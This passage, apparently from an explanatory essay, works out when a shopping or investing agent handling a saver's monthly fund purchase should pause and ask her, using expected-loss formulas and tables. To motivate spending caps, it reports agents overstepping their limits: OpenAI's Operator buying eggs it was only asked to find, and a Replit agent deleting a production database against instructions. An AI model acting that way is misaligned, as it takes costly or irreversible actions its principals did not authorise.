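Maya uses a FIGI because it stays the same through renamings and splits. If her broker's tools accept only tickers, the agent has to look up the FIGI's current ticker before each purchase. For a token, she would record the blockchain and contract address, the supply, and who can change the supply rules. Tom could have written in his order for CRO, "30 billion tokens in total; ask me about any proposal to create more".

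The reason in the order helps the agent handle events that Maya didn't foresee. Suppose the fund keeps its water utilities but starts lending out its shares. No trigger covers this, but the agent can see that she would still own water utilities, so it can mention the lending in the next summary. With only the triggers, the agent couldn't tell whether the lack of a matching trigger meant the lending was acceptable. The order still needs triggers because the agent would otherwise have to decide for itself whether 77% in water was enough.

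The end date follows OpenAI's rule about renewal. The drawback is that Maya's saving stops in March 2028 if she misses the message and the reminders. She could choose a longer period, or leave out the end date and rely on the triggers.

The limits guard against an agent that does too much. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. But a written limit may not be enough. In another incident, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a company's production database after the founder had told it to change nothing. So Maya should also use the account to enforce the spending limit. If she moves only $200 a month into the account where the agent can trade, it can't spend next month's money early, however it interprets her instructions.

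### When is a question worth its cost?

No order can list every change, so the agent also needs a general rule. Let p be the chance that Maya would reject the changed fund if she knew about it, and L her loss from each unwanted purchase. Let D be her loss from delaying a purchase she does want, and c the cost of asking her, including the value of her time. Let n be the number of purchases that would go through before anyone noticed the change.

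If the agent keeps buying, the expected loss is the chance that she would object multiplied by the loss on all n purchases:

p × n × L.

If it pauses and asks, she always bears the cost of the question, and she also bears the cost of the delay if she wanted the purchase after all:

c + (1 − p) × D.

Pausing is better when the second amount is smaller than the first, which gives

p > (c + D) / (nL + D).

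Suppose L is $30, D is $1 and c is $2. These figures are illustrative, although a month's delay on $200 would cost about $1 if the fund earns 6% a year. The threshold is 3/31, or about 10%, for a single purchase, and 3/361, or about 0.8%, if 12 purchases would go through before anyone noticed. The next table shows how the threshold changes with L and n.

| Purchases before anyone notices | L = $5 | L = $30 | L = $100 |
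|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 19% | 3.3% | 1% |
| 12 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.25% |

A standing order repeats its mistakes, so an agent can justifiably ask a question that would be a nuisance before a one-off purchase. If Maya reads every statement closely, n, the number of mistaken purchases before she notices, is about 1, and the agent can leave more of the checking to her. For most savers n is probably larger, and it may be largest when the stakes are high. The 73 users in the study by Mittal and colleagues tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice.

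The agent can also make the next purchase while it waits for a reply. If m purchases go through before Maya answers, this costs c + p × m × L. Asking while buying is better than saying nothing when p exceeds c/((n − m)L), but worse than pausing when p exceeds D/(mL + D). With the same figures, m = 1 and n = 12, those limits are 2/330 (0.6%) and 1/31 (3.2%). The agent then has three possible responses. The values of p below are guesses, meant only to show how the rule works.

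| Change in the fund | Guess at p | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A new ticker, with the same holdings | 0.1% | Keep buying |
| The fee rises from 0.20% to 0.25% | 2% | Buy this month and ask |
| Water utilities fall from 94% to 77% | 15% | Pause and ask |
| Toll roads replace the water utilities | 90% | Pause and ask |

If the agent learns of a change early enough, it can ask before the next purchase and avoid choosing between buying and pausing. If the fund sends its 60-day notice on 15 April, for example, the agent has two weeks before the purchase on 1 May. If Maya answers in that time, no purchase is delayed, and the question is worth asking whenever p exceeds c/(nL), or about 0.6% for 12 purchases.

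### Where the rule is weak

The agent has no good way to estimate p. Nobody has published figures on how many savers reject a given change in a fund, and with a threshold of 0.8%, the agent must distinguish a 1 in 200 chance from a 1 in 50 chance. Language models' answers also often sound more certain than they should. Of the 17 people who rated that failure for Mittal and colleagues, 13 had experienced it. But the estimate needs to be precise only near the threshold. The agent should pause over the toll roads whether p is 30% or 90%. For smaller changes, Maya's written triggers are better than any estimate, because she has already decided that the agent should ask at 79% in water.

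The formula also assumes that Maya replies within a month. Suppose she takes a year and then wants all 12 purchases. The first would be 12 months late, the second 11, and so on, for a total of 78 months of delay, which would cost about $78. If the agent expected this, it should pause only when p exceeded 80/438, or about 18%. The agent should therefore pause only for large changes when a saver rarely answers. Maya's order should also specify what the agent does if she doesn't reply. For example, it could put the waiting money into something that earns interest.

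Frequent questions create a different problem, because people stop reading them. Wang and colleagues warn that an approval step can decay into a rubber stamp. Suppose Maya reads only a fraction q of the questions and approves the rest unread. The threshold becomes

p > (c + D) / (qnL + D).

If she reads a quarter of them, it rises from 0.8% to 3.3% for 12 purchases. And q will probably fall as the agent asks more questions. An agent that asks whenever p is 1% will hear "carry on" about 99 times in 100, and after a few dozen of those Maya could reasonably stop reading. Each question therefore takes attention away from later ones, which the formula leaves out if c covers only the minutes she spends on the current one.

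Agents may still ask too rarely. Mittal and colleagues counted 276 complaints about agents that took consequential steps without asking, and 81 about agents that asked needlessly. The people they surveyed also rated needless questions among the least serious failures. But most of the complaints came from coding communities, where a developer can often answer at once. Someone who set up a monthly order to avoid thinking about it may have much less patience for questions.

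Her agent can save some of that patience by putting small changes in a quarterly summary and interrupting her only for the triggers she wrote down and for changes that defeat her stated reason. The wording matters too. If a broker asks her every month to approve "$200 of NWTR", she sees the same request whether the fund owns waterworks or toll roads. The 12 approvals cost her $24 a year at $2 each. A request like this is much harder to approve by habit: "NWTR was 94% water utilities when you chose it. It is now 20% water utilities and 80% toll roads. I have paused the purchase due on 1 July. Do you still want it?"
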